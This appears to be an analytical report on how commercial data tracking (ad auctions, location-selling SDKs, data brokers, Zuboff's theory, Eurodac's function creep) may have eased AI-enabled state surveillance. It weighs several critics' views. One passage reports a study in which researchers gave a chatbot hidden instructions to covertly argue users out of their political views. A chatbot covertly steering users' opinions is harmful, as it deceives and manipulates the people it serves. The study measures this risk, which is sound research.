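# Surveillance Capitalism and Datafication as Preparation for AI-Enabled State Power

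## How personal data became a commodity, and what preparing the ground means

For about twenty-five years, companies have recorded what people do on websites, on phones and in shops, and have analysed and sold the records. Much of the money comes from advertising, where a firm can charge more for an ad slot if it can describe who will see it. Governments want many of the same records for policing, border control and intelligence, and machine learning now lets a small staff search them at a scale that would once have required a very large one. Critics of the data trade, including the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff, argue that the commercial systems people put up with made AI-driven state surveillance easier to build, justify or accept. This report calls that argument the preparation claim.

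Gina Romero, the UN special rapporteur on freedom of assembly and association, makes a strong version of the argument that commercial data collection has made state surveillance easier. In *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk*, an August 2026 report from the Committee to Protect Journalists, she says that technology companies, by designing their systems around data harvesting, built the infrastructure that states now exploit. The obvious reply is that states have always wanted records and would have got them anyway. Who is right depends largely on what the companies collect, who ends up with it, and what "made easier" means.

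### Datafication, dataveillance, surveillance capitalism

Datafication means turning parts of life, such as movement, friendship or mood, into records that someone can count and analyse. A walk to the shops leaves little trace by itself, but if the walker carries a phone with location switched on, it becomes a list of timestamped coordinates. A company can store that list, combine it with millions of others, and search it years later for a purpose nobody originally had in mind. The term applies regardless of who does this or why, so it covers both a hospital that digitises its charts and a fitness app.

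Roger Clarke, an Australian information-systems consultant, defined dataveillance in *Information Technology and Dataveillance* (1988) as "the systematic use of personal data systems" to investigate or monitor what people do or communicate. He thought its great attraction was low cost. Watching a person or tapping a telephone takes staff, while a computer can check records around the clock, so he expected more organisations to monitor more people routinely. He did not regard surveillance as evil in itself, but he saw that a whole population could be monitored without one giant database. It would be enough to have many separate systems of personal data, a network connecting them, and a consistent way of identifying the people in them. He judged that the systems and the network already existed but that consistent identification did not, because names, birth dates and social-security numbers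 matched people to their records too unreliably.

Surveillance capitalism is Zuboff's name for an economy that takes human experience as free raw material and sells predictions of behaviour. The term describes a business model, whereas dataveillance describes a technique that police forces and banks used before the web existed. In *Surveillance Capitalism Revealed*, de Medeiros, Glatzl Junior and Lifschitz (2024) observed a small part of this economy. They routed a phone's traffic through a proxy server so they could read every message the phone sent, then opened samsung.com. The visit triggered connections to Facebook, Twitter, TikTok, Pinterest and several advertising firms, including one that runs auctions for ad space. They then found Samsung ads on a Brazilian news site. Zuboff's larger theory, that this economy merges with state surveillance, assumes that such records are already traded.

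### One location reading, from phone to broker

GPS Speedometer, an Android app with more than ten million downloads, needs the phone's location to show how fast the phone is moving, so users have good reason to grant access. In August 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, reported that the app was sending precise coordinates to the advertising company BidMachine without notifying users. EFF's staff found this by intercepting the app's traffic. The app contained BidMachine's software development kit (SDK), ready-made code that developers add to earn income from ads. Android has no separate location permission for this code, so once a user lets an app read the phone's position, the SDK can read it too, to within about 160 feet and sometimes 10.

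At this first step the record is a location, and both the app and the ad company hold it. The developer may not realise that the ad company has it. EFF identified four SDKs, from BidMachine, InMobi, Verve and Huawei, that pass on location by default whenever the app has permission to read it. Verve's practice is less intrusive because it rounds the readings, which EFF confirmed from Verve's published code. Developers have little incentive to switch the feature off, since InMobi advises that ad slots with a location attached typically earn more. BidMachine told EFF that it receives no location data unless the user has granted the app permission, and that app publishers are responsible for consent.

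EFF's capture ends at BidMachine's server. From a server like that, a reading can enter real-time bidding, the automated auction that fills most ad space on websites and apps. EPIC and ICCL Enforce's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, Penalties, and Other Relief* (2025) describes how the auction works. The two groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center in Washington and a unit of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, filed it against Google with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. The complaint presents one side's case, and Google denies wrongdoing, but the account of the mechanics comes largely from Google's own technical manuals.

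When an app or website has ad space to fill, a firm acting for the publisher assembles a "bid request", a short file about the person who will see the ad. The file generally leaves out the person's name, but it can contain an identifying code for their phone, the name of the app or the exact address of the web page, the make of the device, the time, and a latitude and longitude. It can also include labels that data brokers supply from an industry list of about two thousand traits, and codes for the subject of the page, such as bankruptcy, divorce or cancer.

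The precision of the location data at this stage depends on who runs the auction. According to Google's *Geographical Targeting*, Google gives bidders only a coarse location shared by a sufficiently large number of users. EPIC and ICCL Enforce object that Google does not reveal how coarse it is. If the FTC's allegations against one broker are right, other exchanges have sent out precise coordinates.

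The exchange, the marketplace that runs the auction, then sends the file to many bidding firms at once and collects their offers in under a tenth of a second. One advertiser wins and the phone displays its ad, but the losing bidders have also received the file. Google publishes a list of 2,365 companies certified to receive its requests, and its rules forbid them to keep the data. But the industry's trade body has acknowledged that there is no technical way to limit what a recipient does with the data, and in an internal discussion around 2014 Google staff found it hard to tell what buyers were doing with it.

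Some of the recipients are data brokers. *Explaining data broker* (Rijo, 2026) defines a broker, for the advertising trade, as a company that collects personal information about people with whom it has no direct relationship and sells or licenses it to others. California's registry now lists 575 of them. In December 2024 the FTC announced *In the Matter of Mobilewalla, Inc*, a case against a broker in the state of Georgia. According to the FTC, Mobilewalla bid in auctions on behalf of clients and kept the contents of the bid requests even when it lost, which violated the exchanges' terms. The company estimated that about 60 per cent of its consumer data came from the auctions between January 2018 and June 2020, when it gathered more than two billion distinct advertising identifiers.

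The broker stores the single reading as one row in a history, with an identifier, latitude, longitude and time. The FTC alleged that Mobilewalla added data from other brokers, including phone numbers in plain text, and worked out home addresses from where phones spent the evening. It advertised more than five years of stored data. Advertisers, analytics firms and other brokers could license the raw rows or order data on phones selected by a characteristic of their users, such as being pregnant or a Hispanic churchgoer. The people in the files generally had no dealings with Mobilewalla and did not know it held data about them. The company settled, and the final order bars it from collecting data from the auctions for any purpose except bidding. The FTC describes the order as its first action to treat this kind of collection as an unfair practice.

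Some apps also send location data directly to brokers. Reporters at the Belgian newspaper L'Echo told CPJ that a US broker gave them a free sample covering two weeks of 2025, with about one million devices and 100 million locations, and that they could identify people in it. Joseph Cox, a journalist who has covered the trade for years, cautioned CPJ that purchased data sometimes "isn't that good" and may need cleaning before use.

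The usual figures for how often this happens date from May 2022, when the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) estimated that the auctions exposed the online activity and location of an average person in the United States 747 times a day, and of an average person in Europe 376 times. ICCL's *Note on scale of Real-Time Bidding data broadcasts* (2022) makes clear that these figures count broadcasts sent rather than ads shown, and one broadcast can reach many firms. The figures are now out of date, but ICCL's *RTB online ad auctions* still gives them, and no newer count per person seems to have replaced them. The closest is a total that ICCL's investigators obtained from Google in 2023, of 31 billion broadcasts a day about people in the United States. That total covers only Google, while the 747 figure covers the whole industry, so comparing them does not show a trend. Google has since changed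 some of what it sends, and in 2026, after a class-action settlement, it began offering a setting, off by default, to limit what the auctions share about a user.

### Four claims under one name

Someone can accept every step of that trail and still reject the preparation claim, because the trail ends at a broker and the claim is about the state. People who make the claim tend to connect the two with one of four further arguments.

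- **Supply.** Companies provided the data and the tools with which governments now watch people. Agencies' purchases from brokers are the main exhibit. This could be true even if no citizen had ever changed their mind about anything.
- **Law.** Commercial practice shaped the rules, either because legislators left the trade alone until it was too established to touch, or because judges measured privacy against what people already gave away. The place to look in the United States is the third-party doctrine, the rule that people lose constitutional protection for information they hand to a company.
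- **Acceptance.** Years of tracking by companies changed what people find ordinary, so that they mind less when the state does it. The name for this is normalisation. It is easy to confuse with digital resignation, which means putting up with data collection because resisting seems futile, and which involves no approval at all.
- **Objection.** The same systems weakened people's ability to resist, including people who still mind very much. Critics of social media have in view scattered attention and thinner communities. Fear is another route. The journalist Jack Poulson told CPJ of a source inside a surveillance company who realised that location data from their two phones could reveal that they had met, and who then stopped talking to him.

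One of these claims can be true while another is false. An agency might rely heavily on data purchases that the public would reject if it knew about them, which would make the supply claim true and the acceptance claim false. Social media could weaken a protest movement in a country whose police had never bought personal data. The remedies also differ, since a ban on sales to government would address supply without changing people's habits.

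### Cause, helpful condition or forerunner

Each of the four is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. For a state system that tracks people, the question is what the government would have had if the advertising auctions, SDKs and data brokers had never existed. If it would have had nothing, or nothing on that scale, the commercial systems were a cause. If it would have built something similar, but later, at greater expense or covering fewer people, they were a helpful condition. If it would have had much the same system at about the same time, they were only a forerunner, similar but earlier. The order of events can't show which they were, because the commercial systems came first in all three cases.

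In the mid-1960s the US government considered a national data centre, officially to support economic and social research. Representative Frank Horton argued at the hearings that scattered records protected people because they were impractical to gather, and the plan was dropped amid such concerns. In 1985 the Australian government proposed a general-purpose identity scheme, which it scaled back and then withdrew in 1987 after the public objected. Clarke, who describes both cases, adds that the few countries to have considered such a scheme in peacetime had rejected it. Governments therefore wanted to combine records decades before ad tracking existed, and advertisers did not create that demand. In these cases, though, opposition stopped them. If companies later assembled, for their own reasons, the kind of records that opposition had kept governments from assembling, then "forerunner" seems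 too weak a word for the companies' role.

The advertising identifier is the best example. Consistent identification was the condition that Clarke found missing in 1988. Phone operating systems now assign each device a code so that advertisers can recognise it. The code identifies a device rather than a person, and the user can reset it, so it is a poor way to identify someone on its own. But some brokers sell services that match these codes to names and street addresses. This reasonably supports calling the commercial systems a condition that helps state tracking, but not a cause of it, because governments have other ways to locate a phone, such as the telephone company's records.

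Better evidence would come from cases where the supply of commercial data was interrupted. The FTC alleged that Mobilewalla collected identifiers paired with locations for more than 183 million devices in 2021 and over 10 million in early 2022, until news outlets exposed the practice. Suppose an agency had relied on that data for tracking. If it stopped tracking when the data stopped, the data was a cause of the tracking. If it got the same information by court order at greater cost, the data was only a convenience. If it switched to another broker, Mobilewalla did not matter, but the data trade as a whole still might have.

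The other claims need different tests. The claim about the law can be tested by looking at the reasons judges and legislators gave, and at whether the rule existed before the practice. For the claim about acceptance, finding that people who are relaxed about Google are also relaxed about the police is weak evidence, since a trusting temperament would produce both attitudes. An experiment that varies people's exposure to commercial tracking would be more informative, as would a survey that follows the same people over years. The claim about objection needs comparisons between places or periods with more and less social media, and it is hard to rule out the effects of other differences between them.

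People can accept only the data collection they know about, so the silence of someone who has never heard of a bid request is neither consent nor resignation. EFF notes that many phone users do not know that the permissions they give an app extend to outside code within it. Some developers do not know this either. After hackers exposed files from the broker Gravy Analytics in 2025, thousands of apps were identified as possible sources of its data, and many of the developers whom journalists contacted denied any relationship with the company. Ingo Dachwitz, a German reporter who covers this trade, knew that a weather app was logging his movements, but he told CPJ he was still stunned to find himself in a broker's sample.

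If anyone knowingly tolerated the auctions, it was regulators. The British data-protection authority explained publicly that bidders might see even which health condition a person had been reading about (ICO 2019), and ICCL complains that it then took no action. The public has knowingly lived with only the visible part: ads that follow people from site to site, permission prompts, and free services. An argument based on public acceptance therefore has to show that getting used to the visible part made people readier to accept the rest once they learned of it, and to accept it from the state.

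## Zuboff's case that company data extraction merges with state power

Zuboff (2022), in *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy*, argues that companies hid what they were doing, that governments let them carry on because they wanted the data too, and that company and state surveillance are now merging. Public acceptance plays only a small part in her account. The paper extends the theory of her 2019 book, *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. It is an openly partisan essay that draws on company documents, leaks, journalism and interviews with six unnamed insiders.

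### What Google found in its logs

In 2000 Google had an admired search engine but no reliable way to make money from it. It planned to sell licences for the engine to other companies. After the dotcom crash, its investors threatened to leave. Over the next year or so, Google's data scientists re-examined the traces that people left when they searched and browsed, which had seemed like waste. Google needed some of these traces to improve the engine. Zuboff calls the rest behavioural surplus, meaning data that a company collects beyond what its service needs and uses to predict what its users will do. Google was rescued by predicting the click-through rate, which is how likely people are to click on an ad.

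The surplus did not depend on what people chose to reveal. A 2003 patent application that Zuboff quotes describes how to infer a user's profile even when the user has left details out for privacy reasons.

Google's revenue rose by 3,590 per cent between 2001 and 2004, the year it went public. Zuboff calls this the surveillance dividend and thinks it explains why investors and start-ups everywhere copied Google's model. But the increase starts from a low base, and it includes both what Google earned by profiling people and what it earned because far more people were searching. More searches could raise ad revenue without profiling, since an airline that wants to reach someone who has just typed "cheap flights" doesn't need to know that person's history.

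In Zuboff's terms, the companies sell prediction products, which are estimates of what a person or group will do, to buyers who profit from knowing. She compares the trade to a futures market in human behaviour instead of wheat or oil. A Facebook document from 2016 describes a system that took in trillions of data points a day and produced more than six million predictions a second. Advertisers are the main buyers, but political campaigns buy too. The ad auctions that broadcast people's locations are one market for these predictions.

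More data generally makes for better predictions, so a company that sells predictions gains by collecting data everywhere, including in homes, cars and clinics. Zuboff therefore rejects the popular phrase "attention economy". A phone may still transmit its owner's location after they have put it away and stopped paying attention to it.

Zuboff's theory becomes political through her concept of instrumentarian power, the power to know and shape behaviour through digital systems, without force. She distinguishes it from totalitarian power, whose model is Orwell's Big Brother, a regime that uses terror and wants every mind to hold its single truth. Those with instrumentarian power need not care what anyone believes. They adjust what people see, and which prompts and rewards people receive, until enough of them do what is wanted, and the targets may never notice. Zuboff also says that this power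 can be owned or rented. A government could therefore hire the system or take it over instead of building it.

Zuboff's language has since hardened. Zuboff (2026) blames a group of corporate power brokers for democratic collapse around the world in *They steal our data, they steal our democracy*, an essay for the Spanish newspaper El País. The headline calls them "totalitarians-for-profit", though an editor may have chosen that term. Whoever chose it, the term blurs a useful distinction between totalitarianism and the kind of power she had been describing, which a reader watching for camps and secret police would miss.

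### Four stages

Zuboff divides the history of surveillance capitalism into four stages. In each stage, the companies enter a new kind of business, gain a say in decisions that public institutions or individuals used to make, and do a new kind of damage.

| Stage | What the companies do | What they come to decide | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodification of behaviour | Collect data about people, secretly and in bulk | Who may know what about a person | Loss of privacy, and a flood of false information |
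| Concentration of knowledge | Turn the data into predictions with AI that few others can build | What gets studied, and who sees the results | A widening gap between what people know and what others know about them |
| Remote behavioural actuation | Use the predictions to steer conduct | How individuals and groups behave | A manufactured picture of events in place of a shared one |
| Systemic dominance | Use their control of essential digital systems to set terms for governments | What elected governments are able to do | Loss of the social bonds on which rights depend |

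She says that each stage creates the conditions and "the scaffolding for the next". Machine learning needs large amounts of data, so the companies that had collected the most could build the best predictive systems, and newcomers without it struggled to catch up. The leaders also hired the experts who could build these systems, and more than 211 AI professors took full-time or part-time jobs in industry between 2004 and 2018. Detailed predictions about individuals then let companies target them, and targeting worked better because false and inflammatory material was already circulating freely. Finally, once whole countries relied on a few companies' systems, those companies could refuse governments' requests, as Apple and Google did in 2020 when European states wanted changes to their phones for contact-tracing apps.

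Zuboff argues that regulators who target later harms, such as disinformation, will fail unless they also end the secret data collection that comes first. She compares regulating that collection, instead of ending it, to limiting the hours a child may work in a factory.

The step from data to AI has the most support, but the step to dominance over governments is much weaker. Apple could refuse the European ministers because it controls the iPhone's operating system, and it would have had that control even if it had never profiled anyone. The two companies were also keeping data from states in that dispute. Zuboff reads the episode as private power usurping public power, which may be right, but companies that overrule governments are not obviously merging with them.

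In an interview with El País in December 2025, Zuboff described AI as a continuation of surveillance capitalism. She had already argued in 2022 that companies use AI to extract value from the data they collect, and that AI can't perform without a constant supply of it. She also shows how this changed the companies' standing with the state. In 2018 Congress set up a commission on AI and national security. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, chaired it, and eleven of the thirteen ordinary members were technology executives. In its 2019 interim report, the commission stated that the government depended on the commercial sector for AI, while the industry hardly depended on government business. However, Anthropic and DeepSeek both built leading chatbots without an advertising business. Zuboff could answer that their models still learned from things people wrote for other purposes,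 but that is a weaker link between data extraction and AI than in her second stage, where the companies that own the behavioural data also own the AI.

### The bargain after September 2001

In 2000 a majority of the FTC's commissioners concluded that the online industry would not protect privacy by regulating itself, and proposed a framework for federal protections. Peter Swire, the Clinton administration's former chief counsellor for privacy, later wrote that "everything changed" with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Security took priority over privacy, Congress lost interest in how companies used personal information, and companies that no longer feared a law put less effort into regulating themselves.

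Zuboff sees an unwritten bargain between companies and government agencies, a doctrine she calls surveillance exceptionalism. As the legal scholar Jack Balkin pointed out, information on a company's servers has little or no constitutional protection. Agencies that wanted to predict the next attack therefore had a reason to let companies collect as much as possible and to do without privacy law that might have stopped them. The companies avoided regulation, and the agencies got access to data they could not easily have gathered themselves.

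Officials were fairly open about the arrangement. In March 2013 Gus Hunt, the CIA's chief technology officer, told a technology conference that the agency tried to collect everything and "hang on to it forever". He spoke warmly of Google, Facebook and Twitter as sources. Edward Snowden was in the audience, and later that year he leaked documents about PRISM, a programme through which the National Security Agency (NSA) collected data from nine internet companies. Barton Gellman, who reported on the documents, concluded that American internet companies had become the NSA's largest source of the information it shared. Zuboff also cites Cate and Dempsey's 2017 study of thirteen countries, which found that every government in it collected data in bulk, without suspecting anyone in particular.

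The fairest reading of Zuboff's evidence is that the September 11 attacks removed the most likely obstacle to a business that was already under way. Google had discovered how to profit from behavioral data before the attacks, so the security agencies did not create the business. The United States had also already chosen light regulation. In a 1997 white paper on electronic commerce, the Clinton administration said the private sector should lead and left privacy largely to the companies, a choice Zuboff blames for their rapid growth. Nobody can know whether Congress would have passed the FTC's proposed privacy legislation without the attacks.

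This also complicates the preparation claim. If agencies shielded the companies from privacy law because they wanted the data, then the state helped prepare the way for its own power and did not merely benefit from what advertisers had built.

Zuboff calls the merging of private and state data gathering and surveillance the fusion scenario. The state has an endless demand for information, which the companies meet with an endless supply of data. Her examples include Black activists profiled with data from ad auctions, and Amazon giving police video from its Ring doorbells without a warrant or the owner's consent. After American states banned abortion, prosecutors could turn to the technology companies for evidence against pregnant women. She thinks any group could be targeted next.

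"Merging" covers several different arrangements. An agency may compel a company to hand over data, a power every government claims, or it may buy the data from a broker. A company may also volunteer it. A ban on sales would stop the purchases but not the compulsion, whereas a company that had never stored the data would have nothing to hand over under any of these arrangements. Most of what Zuboff documents is exchange and mutual dependence, which can be just as dangerous to the people whose data is shared but is easier to interrupt than a true merger would be.

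### Can the companies really steer people?

In *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), the novelist and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow accepts that the companies watch people far too closely, but he disputes their power to steer people's behavior. He thinks Zuboff takes the companies' sales talk too seriously, since a firm that sells advertising naturally boasts that its ads can change minds. He argues that the problem is monopoly, because a company that controls search results, or runs the only network where someone's friends are, can narrow that person's choices without any special insight into their psychology.

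Zuboff's main example of steering is Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. In 2020 Britain's Channel 4 News revealed that the campaign had compiled files on almost 200 million American voters from Facebook, commercial datasets and other sources. The campaign had marked some voters, including 3.5 million Black Americans, for "deterrence", meaning that it hoped to persuade them to stay at home. Staff used Facebook's ordinary advertising tools to send these voters messages against Hillary Clinton. Black turnout fell from 66.6 per cent in 2012 to 59.6 per cent in 2016.

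But turnout fell almost everywhere from its record high in 2012, when Barack Obama was on the ballot. According to a Washington Post analysis that Zuboff cites, the drop among Black voters was 5.3 points in swing states, where the campaign was said to have concentrated its targeting, and 4.3 points in the others. By that comparison, the ads could account for about one point of the fall. That might decide a close state, but it is far from the mastery over behaviour that Zuboff describes. She also quotes Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook executive, who said that Trump won because he ran the best digital ad campaign Bosworth had ever seen. Doctorow's warning applies to Bosworth, whose company sold the ads.

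Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert steering much more directly. They built their own chatbot service, recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then assigned 3,160 people at random to three groups for eight weeks:

- A control group used the ordinary chatbot.
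- A "stealth" group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.
- A "single conversation" group used the ordinary chatbot for the whole period and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction. The confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect could be zero. One open conversation moved support by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the stealth effect was just detectable at 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

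The hidden instructions did little, partly because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks only a third of the stealth group had encountered it, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily digest and suggested conversation topics on the home page. Even then 40 per cent never encountered it. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even among people who did receive the argument, and those whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many opportunities to make it did not change their views any more than others. The stealth group also rated the service as more biased and was less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

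This supports Doctorow on hidden persuasion but does not show that the technology is weak. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading chatbots on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. The 21-point shift also suggests that chatbots can persuade, although Velez and colleagues measured it right after the conversation and some of it may fade. The difficulty for a would-be manipulator is getting people into such a conversation without their knowing its purpose.

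The experiment also leaves out much of what worries Zuboff. A chatbot needs an opening in the conversation to influence someone, whereas a social network chooses what appears on the screen. An internal Facebook study in 2016 found that 64 per cent of joins to extremist groups in Germany came from the company's own recommendations. When Facebook changed its feed in 2018 to reward posts that drew comments and strong reactions, political parties in Poland and elsewhere complained that they were publishing more negative material to keep up. Velez and colleagues also didn't vary how much the chatbot knew about each person, so their results can't show what a detailed profile adds.

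Yet the Facebook cases support Doctorow's argument at least as well as Zuboff's. The parties adapted because their voters were on Facebook and they had to stay there to reach them. The company's position explains this without a theory of hidden influence. Money helps protect that position. By one count that Zuboff cites, 94 per cent of the members of Congress with jurisdiction over privacy and antitrust received contributions from the big technology companies' political committees or lobbyists.

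If Doctorow is right about steering, Zuboff's third stage is weaker, but her link between company data and state power mostly holds, because police who want to know who attended a protest need only a record of which phones were there. Doctorow's remedy of breaking up the largest companies would not by itself stop the trade in location histories, since a small broker can sell them as easily as a large company can.

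### A rogue form of capitalism, or the usual one

In *Capitalism's New Clothes* (2019), a review of Zuboff's book, the technology critic Evgeny Morozov argues that she mistakes ordinary capitalism for a rogue form. In his view, companies have always sought cheap inputs and tried to shut out rivals, and some now do so by collecting data. He thinks treating data collection as the underlying problem leads to too little criticism of the rest of the system.

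Zuboff's earlier work gives this some support. Lucas's New Left Review essay *The Surveillance Business* describes the theory that Zuboff and James Maxmin developed before she turned to surveillance. In it, the heroes of economic history were entrepreneurs such as Josiah Wedgwood and Henry Ford, who saw what consumers already wanted and built a new kind of enterprise around it, and the villains were businesses that saw the customer merely as a means. Someone who starts from this theory will naturally see Google as a betrayal of what capitalism could have been, while Morozov sees it as ordinary capitalism.

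PRISM is also awkward for Zuboff's argument. Its nine companies included Apple, which mainly sold devices, and Microsoft, which mainly sold software. The NSA evidently wanted data from any company that had a lot of it, whatever its business model. Zuboff counts Apple and Microsoft among the surveillance capitalists, along with Google and Facebook, but the more kinds of company the label covers, the harder it is to distinguish surveillance capitalism from capitalism in general.

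Her reply rests on the claim that surveillance capitalism was not inevitable. In *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, Zuboff (2019) stresses that people made this economic system, so a democracy can contest it and may even outlaw it. Google's history supports her claim. The company had a capitalist plan to sell licences for its search engine, which would have required far less information about its users. Ordinary profit-seeking could therefore have led to a different kind of internet.

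Zuboff and Morozov differ most over what a ban would achieve. Zuboff wants to abolish secret mass extraction, as earlier movements abolished slavery and child labour, a comparison she repeats in her 2026 essay. If Morozov is right, companies under the same pressure to grow would find another way to get the data, perhaps through consent forms that people don't read. Either way, the advertising business gave companies a reason to keep records, which selling licences would not have done, and agencies later drew on those records. The claim that datafication prepared the way for AI-enabled state power can rest on that alone, whether or not surveillance capitalism is a rogue form of capitalism.

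### Secrecy and tolerance

Zuboff's account weakens the argument that people got used to being tracked by companies and then accepted it from the state. As with the ad auctions, people could hardly get used to something they did not know about. According to Zuboff, Google's founders hid their methods because they expected users and lawmakers to rebel if they understood them. Larry Page avoided anything that might "stir the privacy pot".

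Some of this happened in plain view. When Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006, users protested, but Mark Zuckerberg kept it. After the company loosened its privacy settings in 2009, he explained that it had decided "these would be the social norms now" and had gone ahead. This was an open attempt at normalisation, but it is weaker evidence of whether users came to agree than of what Facebook wanted.

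Zuboff's other answer is closer to digital resignation. She describes people who have "no exit" because nearly every route to work, services and political life runs through the companies' systems, so they come to see the arrangement as inevitable. After the abortion bans, the Washington Post published advice for women on hiding their digital traces, which assumed that everything they did online was already tracked. Zuboff finds it disturbing how quickly this seemed normal. But a woman who follows the advice, switches off her phone's location and deletes her period tracker is hardly approving of being tracked.

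Snowden's disclosures are the harder test for Zuboff's argument. If secrecy sustained the system, the system should have been in serious trouble once newspapers around the world reported that agencies were taking data from the companies, but the companies kept growing. Zuboff can say that by then both users and governments depended on them, which is plausible. But secrecy then explains the early years much better than the later ones, when people knew a good deal and kept using the companies' services. They do not seem to have done so out of trust, since decisive majorities in the American surveys Zuboff cites from 2020 and 2021 had lost faith in the technology companies.

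## The case that records kept for one purpose get used for another

Zuboff's argument is about companies that hid what they did and profited from it. A town hall may keep a card on every resident openly and without profit, but the police may still search the cards later. Some critics therefore base the preparation claim on the records themselves, arguing that once a record exists, someone will find another use for it, whatever its original purpose.

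### Why keep data without a use for it

*Big Data* (2013), by Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier, popularised the word datafication. *Datafication* (Mejias and Couldry, 2019) explains that the book distinguished datafication from digitisation because software can search and analyse datafied material. A photograph of a page is digital, but nobody can search its words until software converts the image to text.

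Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier, who were enthusiastic about big data, argued that much of the value of data lies in uses nobody had in mind when collecting it. Nobody can describe an unknown use in advance, so they saw little sense in asking for consent to each use and preferred to hold the users of data responsible for any harm. Their advice to companies is close to what the critics fear, because it makes later reuse a main reason to keep data at all.

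The Dutch media scholar José van Dijck answered them in 2014. She used the term dataism for the belief that online data show human behaviour as it is, together with trust in the institutions that hold the data. She argued that companies shape the behaviour they record by constantly adjusting features such as the "like" button. The analyst's question shapes the result too. In one study, people who had searched for "home mortgage" seemed to move on to insurance, then furnishings, then patio accessories, but this pattern appears only if the analyst already wants to know what new homeowners buy. Her critique also implies that, even when records are used openly, an official may misjudge a person by treating a click or a missed payment as a plain fact outside the setting that gave it meaning.

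### The comparison with colonialism

Nick Couldry of the London School of Economics and Ulises Mejias of the State University of New York at Oswego argue in *Making data colonialism liveable* (2019) that datafication is literally a new stage of colonialism. In their account, colonial powers took land and resources and made this seem normal, and companies now do the same with everyday life. Colonial wealth made industrial capitalism possible, and they expect data to support whatever follows it. They think Zuboff's theory is too narrow because it blames a few rogue companies that reform could correct, when logistics firms, employers and security contractors such as Palantir also depend on extracting data.

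The obvious objection to the theory of data colonialism is that colonialism killed and enslaved people on a vast scale, and data collection doesn't. Segura and Waisbord raised it in 2019, preferring the term "data extractivism". Calzati, in *Decolonising “Data Colonialism”*, objects that the theory treats colonialism as a fixed essence and neglects its material history. In reply, Couldry and Mejias (2021), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, accept that physical violence plays a smaller part today. They argue that violence was only one of colonialism's methods, that legal and technical methods partly replaced it, and that the core of colonialism was a claim by a few to the world's resources.

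That reply keeps the word by broadening its meaning, but the broader meaning explains less. It may account for companies' sense that they are entitled to the data, but it explains little about how a particular file gets from a marketing department to a police force. The comparison works better for governments, because colonial rulers also used information technology to administer and watch the people they ruled. Couldry and Mejias's *Data Colonialism Comes Home To The US* (2025) applied their theory to the US Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk, which had gained access to federal records. It argued that surveillance capitalism could no longer explain this, since making money was not the only aim.

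Leslie, Katell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* that focusing on companies can also hide older forms of domination, including administrative control. Much of the strongest evidence about reuse does come from administrators.

### How a record gets a second use

Function creep is the use of a system or dataset for purposes beyond its original one. The Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops found that hundreds of publications a year used the term but that nobody had written a paper about the concept. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it more narrowly, as an "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore contestable change in what a data-processing system properly does. The change must be one of kind, not just growth, and so gradual that people miss the moment to argue about it. Koops sees calling something function creep as a way to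 demand that argument after the fact.

Eurodac, the European Union's fingerprint database for asylum seekers, was created for one purpose and later used for another. EDRi's *Eurodac database repurposed to surveil migrants* summarises this history. EDRi is a network of European digital-rights groups that opposes the database's expansion.

1. **The record exists.** From 2003, member states took asylum seekers' fingerprints to work out which country had to handle each claim, usually the one the person had entered first. The central file held little beyond the prints, the person's sex, the date and the country.
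2. **A new need arises.** Governments wanted to investigate terrorism and serious crime, and EU lawmakers gave police forces and Europol, the EU's police agency, access to the database.
3. **Reuse costs little.** The prints were already in searchable form. Mark Andrejevic, in a passage that Carrigan (2015) reproduces in *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep*, makes the same point about commercial data: the techniques that predict which customers will change phone company also serve to look for terrorists.
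4. **Nobody asks again.** A person who gave fingerprints to claim asylum had no say when the police gained access to them.

The next expansion began in 2016, when the European Commission proposed adding names, nationalities and facial images, lowering the minimum age to six, and keeping some migrants' data for five years instead of eighteen months. Controlling illegal immigration became an official purpose. Member states also complained that the rules for police access were cumbersome, so the safeguards that had made the earlier reuse acceptable became the next target. By the end of 2019 the database held almost six million sets of fingerprints. The EU adopted a version of the reform in 2024.

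Eurodac doesn't fit Koops's definition perfectly, because legislators debated each change in public. But the people in the database were not those legislators' voters, so democratic approval did not mean that the people affected had consented.

The purpose-limitation rule in European data-protection law is meant to prevent such reuse. It requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and forbids processing incompatible with them. Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, argues that the meaning of "incompatible" is unclear and that security agencies have broad exceptions. *The principle of purpose limitation in data-driven policing* describes a deeper conflict, since police forces adopt data-driven methods largely to combine and reuse data. Kornweitz concludes that function creep is how algorithmic systems normally work. That is convincing for face recognition,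 which one supplier can sell to shops, employers and police forces. It is less convincing for paper card files, which took real effort to reuse, although governments did reuse them.

### The Dutch population register

DataEthics' *Population Improvement 2.0* traces the Dutch register partly to Methorst, who directed the national statistics office in the 1920s and wanted to use statistics to plan and improve the population. Before the war his colleague Lentz added a personal index card for each resident. In 1936 the two men wrote that the data on each person could become so full that "we can speak at last of a paper human" (quoted in Young, *Administration II*). Municipalities used the register for ordinary administration, but its designers had larger ambitions from the start.

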